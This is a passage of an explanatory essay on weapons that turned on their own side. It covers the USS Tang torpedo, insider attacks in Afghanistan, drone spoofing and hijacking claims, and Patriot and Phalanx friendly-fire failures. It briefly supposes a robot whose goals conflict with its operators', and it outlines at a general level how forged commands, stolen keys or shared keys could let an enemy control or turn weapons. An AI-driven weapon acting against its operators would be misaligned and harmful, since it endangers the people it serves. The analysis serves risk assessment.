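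The story of the Soviet anti-tank dogs is harder to trust. In the Second World War the Red Army did train dogs to run under tanks with explosives strapped to their backs, and a lever on the harness set off the charge when it touched the hull. Popular histories say that many of the dogs ran back to Soviet trenches or dived under Soviet tanks. Some add that of the first 30 dogs sent into battle, four exploded near German tanks and six among Soviet troops. Those figures are poorly documented, as is the Soviet claim that dogs destroyed about 300 German tanks.

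Both failures are plausible. A dog frightened by gunfire may well run to the person who feeds it. Trainers had taught the dogs to look for food under Soviet tanks, so a dog that chose a Soviet tank in battle was doing what it had learned. Most Soviet tanks in 1941 ran on petrol, as German tanks did, so it is doubtful that the dogs told them apart by the smell of Soviet diesel, as the popular version claims. Whatever the dogs were responding to, choosing Soviet tanks was the same kind of error a classifier makes when it has learned from the wrong examples.

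There are official records of runaway torpedoes. A gyroscope holds a torpedo on course by moving its rudder. If the gyroscope fails or the rudder jams, the torpedo can circle back to the submarine that fired it. This happened to USS Tang in the Formosa Strait on the night of October 24, 1944. According to the U.S. Navy's damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, the crew had just spent about an hour checking their last two torpedoes and found the steering working freely. The first ran straight. The second turned sharply left, circled, and hit the submarine near the stern about 20 seconds after launch. Nine men survived and 78 died.

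The torpedo had a safety device, a small propeller in the warhead that armed it only after it had travelled about 200 yards, which took some 12 seconds. At 29 knots a torpedo covers about 330 yards in 20 seconds, so this one was armed well before it came back. The device didn't protect the submarine because it measured how far the torpedo had run rather than its distance from the submarine.

The men on the bridge supervised the torpedo about as well as anyone could. They saw its glowing wake curve almost at once and understood the danger, but they had no way to control the torpedo. They put the submarine to emergency speed and turned, which only moved the hit from the middle of the hull to the stern.

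The torpedo that sank USS Tang was the twenty-fourth and last of the patrol. Of the others, 22 had hit enemy ships and one had missed, according to the Navy Department Library's *Tang (SS 306)*. Amusing Planet's *The Submarine Sunk By Her Own Torpedo* (2019) counts at least 30 documented circular runs by American submarine torpedoes during World War II, two of which sank the submarine that fired them. That count is rough, since the site gets the date of the other sinking, USS Tullibee's, wrong by four months. American submarines fired about 14,700 torpedoes in the war, so about 1 shot in 500 is known to have run in a circle, and about 1 in 7,000 sank the submarine that fired it.

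The risk looks larger when measured against the number of submarines. The Navy lost 52, or about 18 percent of those that saw combat, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. Their own torpedoes therefore sank about 4 percent of the submarines lost and a little under 1 percent of those that fought. Both figures are minimums. The Navy learned what probably happened to Tullibee from its one survivor, but most of the other lost submarines had none, so similar sinkings may have gone unrecorded.

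Submariners complained about the older Mark 14 torpedo for years while the Navy's ordnance bureau blamed the captains. Cox (2017) writes in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that the Navy never completely solved that model's tendency to circle. Tang's torpedo was the newer, electric Mark 18. According to a footnote in the damage report, the Navy was developing a device to stop circular runs.

### Insider attacks in Afghanistan

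Replacing a soldier with a robot removes a person who might have attacked the people serving beside him. The best figures on how often that happens come from Afghanistan, where Afghan soldiers, police and guards sometimes shot the foreign troops who worked with them. NATO soldiers called these "green-on-blue" attacks, using green for partner forces and blue for their own. Long War Journal's *Green-on-blue attacks in Afghanistan* (2012, updated until June 2017) gives the yearly figures.

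| Year | Attacks | Coalition deaths | Share of all coalition deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2 | 2 | Under 1% |
| 2009 | 5 | 12 | 2% |
| 2010 | 5 | 16 | 2% |
| 2011 | 16 | 35 | 6% |
| 2012 | 44 | 61 | 15% |
| 2013 | 13 | 14 | 9.9% |
| 2014 | 4 | 4 | 6% |
| 2015 | 2 | 4 | No reliable figure |
| 2016 | 2 | 4 | Not given |
| 2017, to June 17 | 3 | 3 | Not given |

The deaths add up to 155, though the Journal gives a total of 152. It also puts the 2015 share at 80 percent, which probably covers only the first months of that year. More importantly, the coalition classified the number of attacks in which nobody was hurt, so the true number of attempts is higher. In April 2011, Stars and Stripes' *Rising number of coalition troop deaths* (2011) counted 13 deaths so far that year from press reports, while the coalition counted three, partly because its tally predated the latest attack and left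 out killings by hired guards.

Nobody settled why the attackers did it. NATO commanders at first attributed about 90 percent of the attacks to personal quarrels and cultural friction. In May 2012 the coalition's commander, General John Allen, attributed about half to Taliban infiltrators, and in August he said about a quarter were due to infiltration or coercion. CSIS's *Green on Blue Attacks Are Only a Small Part of the Problem* criticized officials' failure to agree on a definition. The difference between infiltration and a personal quarrel would matter for robots as well. An infiltrator is like a robot under someone else's command, and the remedy is to find out who has access. A soldier who shoots his trainer after an argument is closer to a robot whose goals conflict with its operators', and a background check done before the argument would not have revealed it.

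The coalition responded by having an armed "guardian angel" watch over troops who worked with Afghans, and by ordering its soldiers to keep their weapons loaded. Recruits went through an eight-step vetting process, and the Afghan army discharged hundreds of suspected radicals. Attacks fell from 44 in 2012 to 13 in 2013 and 4 in 2014. Some of this fall probably came from the withdrawal of foreign troops, which left fewer potential victims. *Murder on Maneuver*, a statistical study of the attacks, found that they were more likely in regions with more troops, and found no link to the number of civilian casualties in an area.

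### The rate a robot would have to beat

Afghan forces had roughly 340,000 members on paper in 2012, and there was about one known insider attack that year for every 7,700 of them. In 2014, with a similar number on paper, there was one for every 85,000. The real rates were somewhat higher because, as SIGAR found, the payrolls included many soldiers who did not exist. Insiders killed about one in every 2,000 of the roughly 120,000 foreign troops in the country in 2012.

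The 2012 figure is a lenient standard for a robot because it comes from the worst year, in a force that had grown very quickly and that the Taliban were trying to infiltrate. Most armies would expect far better of their own soldiers, although the US Army in Vietnam recorded several hundred cases in which its men were suspected of attacking their own officers and sergeants with grenades. Afghan soldiers and police also killed one another. Those attacks are the closest match to a weapon that turns on the army that owns it, but CSIS found no real reporting on them.

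Even the generous standard would be hard to verify. As with rare errors in air defence, reaching 95 percent confidence would take a long record, about 23,000 robot-years without an attack. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 23 years to build that record, and by then the army would have replaced the software many times.

Armed people also do less harm to their own side through treachery than through mistakes. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle, or almost a quarter, mostly because soldiers misidentified a target. In Afghanistan, insiders caused 15 percent of coalition deaths in the worst year for such attacks. If a robot never turned on its own side but recognised friendly vehicles no better than soldiers did in the Gulf War, most of the harm would remain. Making it much better at recognising them could save more lives than ensuring that it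 never turned on its own side.

Soldiers who turn on their own side usually do limited damage before someone stops them. The 96 attacks in Afghanistan killed an average of 1.6 coalition members each. About 42 percent of the attackers whose fate the Journal lists died, many of them in return fire. Others nearby seldom joined in. In August 2012 a gunner on an Afghan army convoy killed two coalition soldiers as their vehicles passed, and the other Afghans in the convoy reportedly lowered their weapons, fearing that coalition troops would shoot them. In one exception that September, five or six policemen in Zabul province opened fire together and killed four Americans.

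Identical robots would be more likely than soldiers to open fire together, because they share the same faults, but they would also be easier to fix. Afghan officials planned to reinvestigate three-quarters of their army one man at a time, and they could learn little about one unit from finding a suspect in another. If testers found a fault in one robot, they could correct the whole fleet with one update.

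## Whether an enemy has taken over a remotely operated weapon and used it against its owner

An enemy can attack a remotely operated weapon through its control link without capturing it. Enemies have watched the video from military drones, cut their links, sent them off course and probably landed some. But as of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an enemy taking command of a remotely operated weapon and firing it at the army that owned it.

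### What passes between operator and weapon

The operator sends commands to the drone, and the drone sends back video and readings such as height, speed and remaining fuel. The drone also receives signals from navigation satellites, which it uses to calculate its position. Protecting the operator's link doesn't protect these signals, because they don't come from the operator. Between flights, technicians load maps, mission plans, secret keys and new versions of the software, often from a laptop or a portable drive.

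Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, while authentication lets the receiver check who sent it. Video mainly needs encryption. Commands mainly need authentication, because an enemy gains little from reading "turn left" but could steer the drone by sending it. The drone therefore accepts only commands that carry the right code, which the operator's console computes with a secret key.

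A 128-bit code has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An enemy who sent a billion random guesses a second for a year would have roughly a 1 in 10²² chance of getting one false command accepted. Attackers therefore look for a stolen key, a programming mistake, or a function the designers forgot to protect. They could also record a genuine command and resend it later with its valid code attached. Designers can prevent this by numbering the commands, so the drone rejects any number it has already received.

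None of this helps against jamming, which stops commands from reaching the drone. Satellite navigation is another weak point. Armed forces have encrypted satellite signals that are hard to imitate, but many cheap drones rely on civilian signals with little or no protection against imitation.

### Six levels of interference

| What the enemy does | What he needs | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the video | Unencrypted video, a key or a stolen account | Confirmed in Iraq |
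| Jams the link | A strong enough signal | Routine in Ukraine |
| Diverts the drone with a false position | A convincing imitation of satellite signals | Common in Ukraine |
| Brings it down intact | False data that stays convincing until landing, or a valid command | Shown in a test, reported in Ukraine, disputed in Iran |
| Commands it | Messages that pass as the operator's | Reported in Ukraine for one limited command |
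| Fires it at its owner | Control of the flight, the aim and the release, with the owner's forces in range | No confirmed case |

Watching a drone's video is the easiest attack when the video is unencrypted, because the enemy only has to receive the signal. If the video is encrypted, jamming the drone is easier. Diverting a drone with a false position takes more skill than jamming it, because a position that jumps around or contradicts the drone's other instruments may reveal the attack. Landing a drone intact is harder still, because an error of a few metres hardly matters at cruising height but can wreck the aircraft when it lands.

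To command the drone, an enemy has to get past the check on the operator's messages, which isn't necessary for sending it a false satellite signal. To fire the drone's weapon at its owner, the enemy has to steer the drone, see where it is pointing, release the weapon, and stay in control long enough to find the owner's troops. An enemy who can command the drone because he has stolen the key is close to being able to do this too, unless the designers gave the weapon's release a separate key.

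### Watching the video

In the Iraq war, Shiite militants used a $26 program to intercept live video from American Predator drones, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009). American troops found recordings on a militant's laptop in December 2008. *Drone TV* (2009) reports that officials had known about the unprotected link since the Bosnia campaign of the 1990s but assumed that local adversaries wouldn't know how to exploit it. Cost may be one reason they didn't fix it sooner. AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) reports that adding encryption to the ten-year-old system meant upgrading several of its components.

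A senior defence official said there was no evidence that the militants who intercepted drone video had jammed the drones or taken control of them (HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*). That makes sense, because receiving a drone's video does not let anyone send the drone commands.

Ukrainian hackers had more access but could not control Russian drones either. From at least mid-2025 until February 2026, they were inside the accounts of dozens of Russian military personnel and could see drone operators' video, flight plans and chats. Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Belarus's cell towers to bomb Ukrainian power plants* (2026), which relies on the volunteer group InformNapalm, reports that Ukrainian forces used the information to strike command posts, launch sites and positions of Russia's elite Rubikon drone unit. If so, the hackers probably harmed the operators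 more by watching them than they could have by turning one drone against them.

Some reports of "hacked" drones describe only someone viewing a drone's video feed. In July 2026, a Russian war correspondent said that a young soldier had broken into an approaching Ukrainian drone. In the account published in News.ru, the correspondent said the soldier could see the view from the drone's camera but did not mention him steering the drone.

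### Jamming and false positions in Ukraine

How a drone reacts to jamming depends on how its software handles a lost signal. Some drones keep going, while others turn back toward the last place where they had good reception. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" describes how his unit exploits the second kind. The unit jams the drone until it turns back, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel.

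The war in Ukraine has involved a very large number of attempts to interfere with drones. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones at Ukraine between January and October 2026, or about 190 a day, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelensky, estimated that jamming had diverted about 40 percent of the drones that attacked Kyiv in early autumn. Dima (2026) cites this estimate in *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești* and also reports that Ukraine stops about 87 percent of Russian drones with electronic warfare and air defence combined. Both figures come from a country at war that wants its defences to look good, and Kyiv is much better protected than most places.

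Many of these drones fly to coordinates entered before launch, so they have little or no control link to attack, and the defenders interfere with their navigation instead. Russia has responded by giving more of them a radio link so that operators can guide them in real time. Dima connects this change with more effective Russian attacks on bridges and depots in October. Ukraine then built a system to jam the new link. When the jamming works, the drones may lose their direction and keep flying over Kyiv and the surrounding area with their explosives, rather than crash.

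An enemy who can divert a drone can't necessarily aim it. If a false signal makes a drone flying to a fixed point calculate its position as 30 kilometres north of the real one, it will arrive 30 kilometres south of its target. To make it hit a particular barracks, the enemy has to know where it was going and keep the false position believable all the way. Much of the interference over Kyiv doesn't attempt this. Phones in the city sometimes show their location as Lima, Peru, and a drone with the same error would get lost without being steered to a chosen place.

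In 2024 many diverted drones went to Belarus, Russia's ally. On the night of November 24, 38 entered its airspace, according to United24 Media, and Belarus sent up aircraft in response. An analyst quoted by Warrior Maven said that spoofing shifts a drone's course gradually and can't just turn it 180 degrees, which is one reason so many ended up in Belarus. Euronews (2024) reported that some returned to Russia. Those returns are the closest spoofing is known to have come to turning a weapon on its sender, but none of these reports describes a diverted drone hitting the forces that launched it.

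### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states

In 2026, diverted Ukrainian drones hit countries that were helping Ukraine. Drones came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours in March, while Ukraine was attacking Russia's Baltic oil ports. One hit the chimney of an Estonian power station less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga but injured nobody (Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026)). On May 7, another exploded at an empty Latvian fuel depot (Höller's *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (2026)). Latvia's prime minister announced her resignation a week later.

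These incidents have continued. Latvia's military judged that a drone that crashed there on November 2 was probably Ukrainian, according to EconoTimes' *Latvia Says One Drone Was Likely Russian, Another Likely Ukrainian* (2026).

It's unclear how much of this Russia intended. A spokesman for Ukraine's Foreign Ministry told The Kyiv Independent that Moscow redirects the drones "on purpose" (*How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*, 2026). Lithuania also accuses Russia of steering them into NATO airspace. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in May, up from three at the start of 2025, with effects up to 450 kilometres away.

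But Russia would need many transmitters simply to protect its ports, and these would send some drones off course without anyone choosing where they went. Western officials described the March incidents as accidents. Distance also makes accidents more likely, since some targets were as much as 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory and small navigation errors grow over a long flight. The crashes could also have been deliberate, because Ukraine keeps attacking the same few ports, so Russia can often guess where a drone is going, which it would need to know to push one roughly toward a neighbour.

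RNT Foundation's *Russia attacks NATO with drones* (2026), a note from a group concerned with satellite navigation, raises another possibility, that Russia attacks with its own drones and blames spoofing. This doesn't explain the main incidents well, because Estonia's security service identified the drone at the power station as Ukrainian and Ukraine apologized for those in Finland and Latvia. In future cases, though, investigators will need the wreckage to tell a diverted drone from a deliberate attack.

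### Drones brought down intact

In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly undamaged RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone flown by the CIA. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had overwhelmed the drone's satellite navigation with a false signal, so that it landed in Iran as if it were returning to base (*Exclusive: Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*). American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the Iranian claim was "ludicrous".

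Both accounts have difficulties. Dawn reported that the Sentinel's software would fly it back to its base if it lost the link to its pilots. This makes the Iranian account more plausible, because no pilot would notice the drone flying to the wrong place. However, American engineers pointed out that the Sentinel relied mainly on inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's own movements and doesn't need a satellite signal. Iran would have had to fool or override that system to give the drone a false position. *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that several American experts doubted Iran could do this.

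A malfunction in flight would not obviously explain how the drone reached the ground in one piece, though an aircraft with faulty navigation may still be able to glide or land. Inside GNSS noted that neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had publicly explained the loss by the following year, so the Iranian account remains possible but unproven. Even if that account is true, Iran made the drone land in the wrong place without ever taking over its controls.

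A test in June 2012 showed that a simpler version works. Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas took a small civilian helicopter drone to White Sands in New Mexico at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. While the drone hovered at about 60 feet, they sent it false satellite signals from a hilltop a kilometre away. According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, the signals made the drone calculate that it was rising, so it descended to correct the error. The transmitter cost about $1,000, but the software took four years to develop.

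Humphreys (2012) described the test to Congress in *Taking It to the House* as a warning about civil drones, which depended heavily on unprotected satellite signals. The test is much weaker evidence about military drones with encrypted navigation, but it suggests that a cheap weapon with civilian parts might be vulnerable. The same effect seems to have appeared in the war in Ukraine. According to Axe (2025) in *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones*, false altitude data made some explosive Shahed drones descend gently onto land or water during a large Russian attack on Odesa in December 2025. The title overstates the evidence, which consists of videos of the landings that don't show Ukrainians choosing where the drones flew.

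Iran made a new series of claims in 2026. On November 16 the navy of its Revolutionary Guards announced that it had taken over an American MQM-170 near the Strait of Hormuz and landed it undamaged. It said the Guards had now captured eight drones intact in the area. The manufacturer describes the MQM-170 as a low-cost aerial target, although it can carry other equipment (Naval Today's *Iran claims capture of US MQM-170 drone near Strait of Hormuz* (2026)). Al-Manar, the broadcaster of Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah, has since carried a claim of a tenth capture.

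There is little evidence beyond Iran's word for its claims of capturing American drones. A spokesman for US Central Command called a similar announcement in October a lie, according to Thanh Niên's *Iran nói 'bắt sống' UAV trinh sát, Mỹ bác bỏ*. La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran affirme avoir capturé un quatrième drone américain MQM-170* (2026) found no independent proof of the November one. When Iran seized an American underwater drone in September, Central Command acknowledged the loss but said the vehicle had already malfunctioned. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’* cites a source there who said it had been defective well before Iran took it.

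Both governments have a motive for their version, since Iran wants to look capable and the United States doesn't want to look vulnerable. A target drone is also very different from an armed Reaper, and may have much weaker protection. Iran did not claim in any of these announcements to have used a captured drone against American forces.

### False commands and stolen passwords

The publicly described case closest to an enemy commanding a drone comes from Secret's unit. For a time, his soldiers posed as the operators of Russian drones and sent the drones false messages telling them to disconnect and then reconnect. The drone would drop its real controller, fail to find another, and fall to the ground.

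This is more than jamming, because the drone acted on a forged instruction. But that one instruction gave the Ukrainians no way to steer the drone or fire. According to Secret, his unit can also lose overnight the ability to bring down a type of drone when Russian engineers change the software or hardware.

An attacker can take fuller control of some civilian drones. Companies sell equipment that lets police take over certain hobby models and land them, because the makers protected the links poorly or used designs that others could work out. A hobby drone that an army has fitted with explosives may have the same weakness. Larger military drones are better protected, and an enemy might find it easier to target the people and computers that control them.

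In 2011, malware at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews fly Predators and Reapers, raised fears that an enemy could take over armed drones. The first reports said that pilots' computers had a keylogger, a program that records everything someone types, but that it had not stopped pilots from flying missions over Afghanistan (eWeek's *U.S. Strategic Drone Fleet Infected by Stealthy Keylogger Malware* (2011)). The U.S. Air Force (2011) replied that the program was a credential stealer, which collects passwords, and that it was on stand-alone systems and had not affected drone operations.

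Robert Kehler, the general in charge of US Strategic Command, said the virus had come "from the wild", probably when someone swapped a hard drive by hand, and had reached only support elements of a ground station (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Treating a Virus*). If he was right, nobody had aimed it at the drones. A thief also has no easy way to collect stolen passwords from a stand-alone computer. Still, common malware had reached equipment that supported armed aircraft, probably on a portable drive, and encrypting the radio link would not have stopped malware that arrived that way.

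### Why there is no confirmed case of the last step

Secrecy could partly explain the lack of known cases. An army that lost control of an armed drone would be embarrassed to admit it, and an enemy who had found a way in would want to keep the flaw secret so that no one fixed it. The wreckage might not reveal what had happened either.

But secrecy probably isn't the whole explanation. Iran has publicized its claims to have landed target drones, and Russia and Ukraine both publish videos of their successes every day. Proof that a drone had been turned against its own operators would be excellent propaganda. Both sides have had strong reasons to try this during five years of war, so the lack of even one confirmed case suggests that such attacks are very rare, if they happen at all.

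An enemy may also have little reason to turn a hijacked drone against its owner. A small attack drone carries one warhead and can fly for perhaps half an hour. If the enemy can send it a false command, making it crash protects his troops at once. To attack with it, he would have to find a target before the battery died, and he has his own drones for that. A Reaper would be more tempting because it carries several missiles and can fly for many hours, but armies also spend the most on protecting the links to drones of this kind.

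An enemy can get some of the benefit of hijacking a weapon without hacking its controls. Lithuania's military intelligence has warned that Russia may use parts of captured Ukrainian drones in attacks on the region's infrastructure and blame Kyiv, according to Euromaidan Press' *The wreckage Russia collects from Ukrainian drone strikes*. Such an attack would look like the work of a stray Ukrainian drone, even though it would not involve Ukraine's control links.

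### Seizing many machines at once

A false satellite signal affects every receiver that picks it up and accepts it, which is how 38 drones could enter Belarus in one night. A forged command works on a whole fleet only if the drones share a key or a software flaw, or if the enemy gets into the computers that manage them.

A similar attack hit communications equipment on the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Attackers got into the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service that Ukraine's military used, and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The modems accepted the commands because they came through the proper channel. The attackers could only switch the modems off, but an intruder in a network that manages armed robots the same way could also fire their weapons.

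Some robots have had flaws that might let an enemy take them over and use them against their owners. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed one in several four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robots used Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to let owners connect them to Wi-Fi. They encrypted and checked the Bluetooth messages, but all used the same built-in key, so anyone who extracted it from one robot could pass the check on the others. An intruder could then run software with full control of the machine. The researchers warned that an infected robot could infect any other vulnerable robot within Bluetooth range without human help.

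Makris and Finisterre said they had gone public after months of trying to get the company to act. Unitree replied that it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them to users. Nobody is known to have used the flaw to take over a large number of robots. These are civilian products, although armies have experimented with guns on similar machines. Bluetooth's short range would slow an outbreak among robots scattered over a battlefield, but would matter much less in a warehouse or barracks, where hundreds might stand side by side.

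The US Army found problems of a different kind in its prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, a network meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The contractor Anduril leads the team building it, which includes Palantir and Microsoft. In a memo dated September 5, 2025, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, warned that the Army couldn't control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code. Chiulli concluded that an enemy might gain lasting access without anyone noticing, and told the Army to treat the system as very high risk.

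After the memo became public in October, Anduril called it an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the review had helped the Army find and reduce the weaknesses. This is a reasonable defence of a prototype, since security reviews are meant to find flaws early. Outsiders can't easily check whether the repairs worked, because armies don't usually publish the details.

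Much of what the memo described would have let an enemy watch. It didn't describe an attack or show that an intruder could have fired anything. But an intruder in a network that shows commanders where everyone is could do serious damage without sending any orders to a weapon. An intruder who moved a friendly company's marker on the map, or relabelled it as hostile, might cause friendly artillery crews to fire on that company. The crews would have authenticated orders from a genuine commander, and every control link would be working properly.

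## When remote-controlled and automated weapons failed and hit their own side

Crews have also fired on their own side without an intruder misleading them. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly jets after their equipment falsely indicated an incoming missile, and three airmen died. Remotely operated weapons break down far more often, but in the publicly known cases, those that stopped responding to their operators flew away, crashed or ran into something, and none fired at their owners.

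### When the operator loses control

On August 16, 1956, the US Navy launched an old, unmanned Hellcat fighter from Point Mugu, on the California coast, as a target for missile tests. It stopped responding to radio commands and headed toward Los Angeles. Two Air Force jets went after it. Their automatic fire-control systems failed to launch the rockets, so the crews aimed by eye, fired all 208 of their rockets and missed every time. The Hellcat ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert near Palmdale, cutting some power lines. The rockets did much more damage than the drone, starting fires that burned about 1,000 acres.

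The software that should bring a modern drone home when it loses its control link doesn't always work. On September 13, 2009, an American crew lost control of a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and it flew on toward the border with Tajikistan. An F-15E pilot destroyed the Reaper's engine with a missile. The link then came back, and the crew steered the drone into a mountainside.

Russia seems to have had a similar problem on October 5, 2024, when one of its jets shot down a Russian S-70, a combat drone roughly the size of a fighter, over eastern Ukraine. Most analysts think the operators had lost control of the drone and the pilot wanted to keep it out of Ukrainian hands, but it crashed in Ukrainian-held territory. The wreckage included the remains of a glide bomb. Russia has not publicly explained what happened.

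In all three cases the drone was far enough from its own side for somebody to chase it, but the crew of the cruiser USS Chancellorsville had only seconds to react. On November 16, 2013, the ship was testing its combat systems off Point Mugu when a target drone that should have turned away flew into its side. Two sailors suffered minor burns, and repairs cost about $30 million. Navy investigators blamed a failure in the control system on shore and a team there that was too slow to recognise it. The harm would have been far worse if the drone had carried explosives.

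A similar accident happened at low speed in the summer of 2025, a few weeks before one of the Navy's drone boats ran into another off California. A support boat was towing a different drone boat when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, and others rescued him. Unlike the Hellcat, these drone boats had autonomy software as well as remote controls.

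The one fatal case of this kind was caused by human error, while the drone's link, camera and missile all worked. In April 2011, a Predator crew in Afghanistan fired a missile at figures they took for Taliban fighters and killed a US Marine and a Navy medic. Pentagon investigators found that analysts in Indiana, who were watching the same video, had doubts about the target that never clearly reached the crew.

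### The SWORDS robots

The best-known story of a robot turning its gun on soldiers is about SWORDS, a small tracked vehicle with a light machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired from a terminal. The Army sent three to Iraq in the summer of 2007. In April 2008, someone at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh asked Kevin Fahey, who ran the Army's ground combat programmes, what had happened to them.

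Popular Mechanics quoted Fahey as saying that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". The magazine added that the robot had swung around in the wrong direction and that the Army had quickly pulled all three robots off the battlefield. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* exaggerated the story as a joke, saying Fahey had described a robot that apparently tried to aim at the soldiers around it. In the remarks that reporters quoted, he didn't say where the gun pointed.

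The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, then overstated its denial. According to Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded* (2008), Foster-Miller spokeswoman Cynthia Black called the story "an urban legend" but described three movements that nobody had commanded. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another, so the company duplicated the wiring and soldered everything twice. The third happened when testers left a robot on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours. Its motor began to overheat, the robot shut the motor off, and the vehicle slid downhill. Black said that all three happened before the robot's safety certification in 2006. Fahey confirmed by email that the robots were still in Iraq.

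Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* reported that the Army kept the armed robots in fixed positions behind sandbags in Iraq because senior leaders worried about safety. A Foster-Miller executive wondered why anyone would not just put the gun on a tripod. In the same article, Fahey said that the turret had moved without a command and that, although the gun had never fired by itself, "everybody lost confidence in it". He blamed rushed development that had skipped thorough engineering.

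The Army and the manufacturer agree that there was unintended movement, and there is no record of unintended firing or injuries. It is unclear when the turret moved, and it may have been before the robots went to Iraq. Popular Mechanics later acknowledged in a clarification that Fahey had given no dates, but opswarfare (2008), which reproduced the clarification in *Is it really an issue of "being taken out of context?*, found it unconvincing. The magazine also explained that Fahey's remark about armed robots losing "10 or 20 years" referred to what a serious accident could do, not to one that had happened.

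Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* pointed out that a SWORDS robot would need a series of malfunctions to aim at its own side and fire. That is reassuring if the turret and the trigger have separate circuits, but if one computer controls both, a single fault might cause both malfunctions.

### Guns that found the wrong target

In October 1989, the automatic Phalanx gun on USS El Paso destroyed a target drone in an exercise and then fired again at the falling wreckage. Some rounds hit the bridge of another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer.

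On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired an anti-ship missile toward the battleship USS Missouri, which launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The usual account is that the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode and shot at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was badly hurt. Some people familiar with the incident doubt this account, since the frigate was more than two miles away and a Phalanx should ignore chaff. They suspect that an operator fired it manually, although there is no evidence for that either.

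Investigators reached a clearer finding in the third Phalanx case. In June 1996, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri during an exercise in the Pacific when the ship's Phalanx shot down the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected safely. The investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire while the A-6 was still within the gun's range. Because the gun selected its own target once the officer allowed it to fire, giving the order a little too early was enough to cause the shootdown.

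On October 12, 2007, a twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun jammed during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, an army training ground in South Africa. It then swung sideways while firing, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. A military spokesman said the gun was computerised and had fired uncontrollably, and early reports blamed its software. The military's board of inquiry later blamed a small broken pin in the mechanism that turns the gun.

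If the board was right, the incident that people often cite as a massacre by a robot gun had little to do with autonomy. But either cause would have looked much the same to the soldiers. The gun's barrels together fire about 18 rounds a second, which leaves no time to reach a stop button.

### A British Tornado and an American F/A-18

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, its software classifies what the radar detects and an operator must approve each attack. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. The shootdowns of 2003 involved one failure in each mode.

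The British jet was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 in the morning on March 23, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), as the Tornado began its descent, its path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on many missiles from around the world. The British board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq actually had.

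The battery sent the aircraft an electronic query to check whether it was friendly and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit display may not have shown it. All coalition aircraft also used a second set of identification codes, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery.

The crew might still have recognised the Tornado if they had seen what other units saw. But their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Their screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired, as the rules for self-defence allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

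In the days after this, a Patriot battery's radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy air-defence system and fired a missile, which damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, quotes a pilot who called the damaged radar "one radar they can't target us with any more" and said that Patriots had been locking onto coalition aircraft regularly.

Commanders also wanted a second look before any more Patriot launches. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* that they tried to get one by leaving batteries in automatic mode but keeping the launchers on standby. The software could select a target, but no missile would fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

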